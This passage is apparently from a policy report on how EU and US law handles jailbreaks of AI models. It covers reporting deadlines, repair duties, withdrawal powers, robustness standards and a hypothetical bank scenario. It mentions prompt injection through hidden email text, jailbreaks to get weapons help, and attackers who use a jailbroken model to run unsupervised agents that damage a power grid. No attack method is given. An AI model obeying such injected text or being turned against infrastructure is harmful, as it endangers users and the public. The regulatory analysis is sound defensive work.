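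### When a jailbreak counts as a software vulnerability

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, even if no serious harm has followed. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users.

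Whether the act applies to an AI model depends on how the developer supplies it. The act covers "products with digital elements", such as a phone app or a program installed on a laptop. It also covers a remote service run by or for the manufacturer if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. The act could therefore cover the hosted model behind a developer's desktop assistant. It generally doesn't cover a model that customers reach only through a website or an API.

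The act also counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. Hidden text in an email that takes over someone's AI assistant fits this definition well. Jailbreaking a chatbot through one's own account to get help with a weapon probably doesn't, because the danger is the answer itself and nobody has broken into the user's computer. The second case is debatable, though, since the attacker did bypass protections on the developer's system, so reporting it would be prudent.

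The act exempts open-source software that its makers don't supply commercially, and places lighter duties on foundations that support such software. But a company that builds a commercial product around an open-weight model is responsible for vulnerabilities in the finished product, including those that came with the model.

### Correcting the fault

The European Commission's *Article 20* contains the act's clearest duty to repair a system. A company that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must investigate the causes and tell the authorities what corrective action it has taken.

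Once these rules apply, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool on a foundation model will be responsible for correcting the tool. It may not be able to repair the underlying model, so it might have to add a filter or switch the tool off. The act requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the suppliers must provide. A bank can use that agreement to require prompt notice of jailbreaks.

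If a repair is a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, *Article 43.4*, on the compliance site myctrl.tools, requires a new conformity assessment to show that the system meets the act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage at the start of the act, a change of operating system or software architecture could count as a substantial modification if it may affect compliance.

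The act treats changes planned in advance more leniently. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that its supplier described in the original assessment don't require a new one. The act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes the supplier foresaw at that stage. A supplier that planned how it would retrain its safety classifier, much as the FDA lets device makers plan updates, would therefore have a good case for releasing each version without a new assessment.

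For most sensitive uses, the new assessment needn't take long. *Article 43*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires suppliers to check their own compliance for uses such as credit scoring, with no outside body involved. The act also allows national authorities, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health, to authorise a system before its assessment is complete.

The July amendments may discourage some thorough repairs. High-risk systems put on the market before the new rules apply are mostly exempt, but the European Parliament and Council confirm that any significant design change after that date obliges the supplier to comply in full. A supplier with an exempt system might therefore add a small filter rather than retrain the model, even if retraining would fix the flaw better. Exempting changes made only to remove a vulnerability would reduce this incentive,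 though suppliers would need to show that they hadn't added new features at the same time.

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and generally to supply security updates free. Where technically feasible, they will also have to separate these updates from new features. This requirement suits a classifier or a code patch, but it is much harder to meet when the repair is part of a new version of the model, because a customer can't accept the new refusals without also accepting other changes in the model's behaviour.

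SB 53 imposes no general duty on developers to repair a vulnerable model, but it requires them to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A small change to a classifier would probably not require a report, but heavily retraining the model might.

### Who can order a withdrawal

"Withdrawal" has a narrower meaning in EU law than in the AI industry. The AI Act defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Suspending a hosted model for everyone, as Anthropic did in June, is closer to a recall.

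*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article requires such evidence only for safeguard requests, though the Commission would presumably need comparable evidence to show that a recall is necessary.

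A developer that ignores one of these requests risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recital reproduced by Springlex, a legal documentation site, describes the requests as a way to enforce the developer's obligations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available. The Commission has had these enforcement powers for only four months.

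Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. A promise to keep a new classifier running, or to let outsiders retest it, could become a legal duty this way. No comparable statute backed the promises Anthropic made to the US government before Fable 5's return.

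Developers also have a right to be heard before the European Commission acts, normally with at least ten working days to respond. The Commission can shorten this period if health or safety makes the decision urgent. Companies that build systems on a model can start the process too, by complaining to the Commission if they think the model's developer has broken the rules.

The July amendments gave the AI Office similar powers over many finished products. It now supervises an AI system when the same company, or group of companies, develops both the system and the model inside it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, regulated products and some systems supplied by financial institutions. The office must notify the relevant authority in a country before it prohibits, withdraws or recalls a system there.

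The AI Office takes longer to decide formally that a company has broken the act. It must first send its preliminary findings and explain what it wants the company to do. It can then impose fines and, to force compliance, daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. If a national authority asks it to investigate a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. These steps protect companies from hasty decisions, but they would be far too slow for a jailbreak that attackers were already using. An emergency order would therefore have to rely on the powers the office shares with ordinary product-safety authorities.

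The US government moved much faster in June because it used export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the supply of technology to foreigners on national security grounds. Under its regulations, the department can send a company a notice requiring a licence for particular exports if it sees an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave much the same reason in the directive.

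The notice requires no public consultation, and the statute exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. Criminal violations can be punished by up to 20 years in prison. The directive was also broader than the ordinary export rules, which generally don't treat green-card holders as foreign persons.

This law is poorly suited to a vulnerable model because it governs who receives a technology. It gives officials no direct way to stop an American from using a jailbreak, require a repair or set a test that a model must pass before it returns to service. Officials can still bargain for these measures by threatening to require a licence. Anthropic has since called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers".

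The June 2 order grants no power to withdraw a model. Global Government Forum reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, wrote that an earlier version of the order's voluntary review scheme had allowed 90 days instead of 30. He added that the reviews would cover only models with a meaningful jump in hacking ability. Officials have also restricted releases informally. According to a column from the law firm Steptoe, the list of about 20 organisations approved to use GPT-5.6 Sol was not public, and nobody could apply to join it.

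California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required large developers to build in a "full shutdown" capability before they began training a covered model. This requirement would have covered copies and modified versions under the developer's control, but not those that others had downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require a shutdown capability, and its main penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

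### Safeguards that have to last

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Developers must guard against attacks that include poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article allows developers to use backup plans to make a system robust, but doesn't require them.

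The article does not specify how a supplier should prove any of this. It calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, but sets no maximum failure rate, number of tests or interval for repeating them. Technical standards were supposed to provide much of this detail, and delays in preparing them were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The code of practice has the same gap. Signatories promise safeguards that are appropriate throughout a model's life and "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as jailbreaks. If the remaining risk becomes unacceptable, they promise measures that may include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A developer could call a classifier that stops 99% of attempts sufficiently robust, but an official worried about an attacker who tries 100 times could reasonably disagree.

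Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has prohibited supplying an AI system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must "reliably prevent" such images, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that people observe or report. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

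According to the European Parliament and Council, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. This standard again includes no number, but comparing products could supply one. In the Reuters tests in January, for instance, rival chatbots refused requests that Grok usually carried out. Under the new rule, a regulator could use such a test as good evidence that better safeguards were available. The regulator would find it harder to judge a product that failed twice in 1,000 tests when its best competitor failed once.

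The standard will also rise as competitors improve, so a safeguard that is adequate now may not be in a year. For open-source releases, the rule takes into account that a developer may be unable to correct copies other people already have.

SB 53, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own safety framework. A company that promises in its framework to retest safeguards every month can therefore break the law by failing to do so. But the company decides what to promise and can later weaken the promise, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

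Lawmakers have some reason not to write a specific test into law, because attack techniques change within weeks and developers might train their classifiers to pass the official test. Lawmakers could still require developers to publish the details of their own tests, which would leave the choice of method to developers but give regulators something to check.

### Keeping the service running

Almost none of these rules require a developer to keep a model available. DORA comes closest, but its duties fall mainly on financial firms that use outside technology, which would normally include hosted models. For services that support critical or important functions, a firm must have an exit plan that lets it stop using a supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently, review it periodically, and identify alternatives it can move its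 work and data to.

Contracts for these services must also provide an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running while the customer moves elsewhere. This requirement conflicts with emergency withdrawal, because a bank might negotiate six months to change suppliers when the developer needs the right to switch off a dangerous model immediately.

A contract could deal with both situations by guaranteeing six months if the developer retires the model for commercial reasons, but allowing immediate suspension if the developer confirms a severe vulnerability or receives a government order. In an emergency, the developer would offer an older model that the bank had already tested. The bank's exit plan would also need to cover a sudden loss of every model from that developer, because the older model might have the same flaw.

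DORA can also lead to a suspension. EU supervisors oversee the technology suppliers on which the financial sector depends most, and their first list in November 2025 included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of these suppliers doesn't deal with a serious risk, national authorities can, as a last resort, require financial firms to temporarily stop using its service. A bank that gets its model through one of these clouds could therefore lose access to the model because of a problem with the cloud provider.

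### A jailbreak at a bank's supplier

Suppose a large Californian developer confirms a universal jailbreak of one of its hosted models at 9 a.m. on Monday, December 14, 2026. A European bank uses the model to screen payments for fraud. Nobody has yet used the jailbreak to do harm, so neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires the developer to report it. The developer withdraws the model at noon, and the bank immediately notices that its screening has stopped.

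The bank now has a reporting deadline, even though the jailbreak never affected it. DORA requires it to report any major technology incident, and an outage can count as one if it exceeds thresholds such as those for downtime and the number of clients affected. The bank must send the first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of discovering it. If it classifies the outage as major at 2 p.m. on Monday, it has until 6 p.m. that day. It must also tell its clients without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests.

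At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the developer learns that attackers used the jailbreak before the withdrawal. They set agents to attack a European power company with no human oversight, and the agents wrecked equipment, caused $2 billion of damage and left hospitals without mains power. Ignoring time zones, the deadlines are now:

| Who reports | To whom | Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Its financial supervisor | DORA, first notice | 6 p.m. on Monday, December 14 |
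| Bank | Its financial supervisor | DORA, intermediate report | 72 hours after the first notice, so by 6 p.m. on Thursday at the latest |
| Developer | A suitable public authority, such as the police | SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 9 a.m. on Thursday, December 17 |
| Developer | EU AI Office | AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay |
| Developer, if it signed the code | EU AI Office | Code of practice (voluntary) | Friday, December 18 |
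| Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53, critical safety incident | Thursday, December 31 |

The bank also owes a final report within a month of its intermediate one. If the attack had happened a month later, the developer would also have had to report it in New York within 72 hours. The Cyber Resilience Act probably adds no further duties, because the attackers used their own accounts on a hosted service. If they had hijacked customers' agents through the developer's desktop app, the developer would have owed an early warning by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

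The bank's contract gives it the best chance of hearing about the jailbreak before the model goes offline. For critical functions, DORA requires contracts to make suppliers report anything that might materially affect their ability to provide the service. If the developer calls the bank as soon as it confirms the jailbreak at 9 a.m. on Monday, the bank has three hours to start its fallback before the model goes offline.
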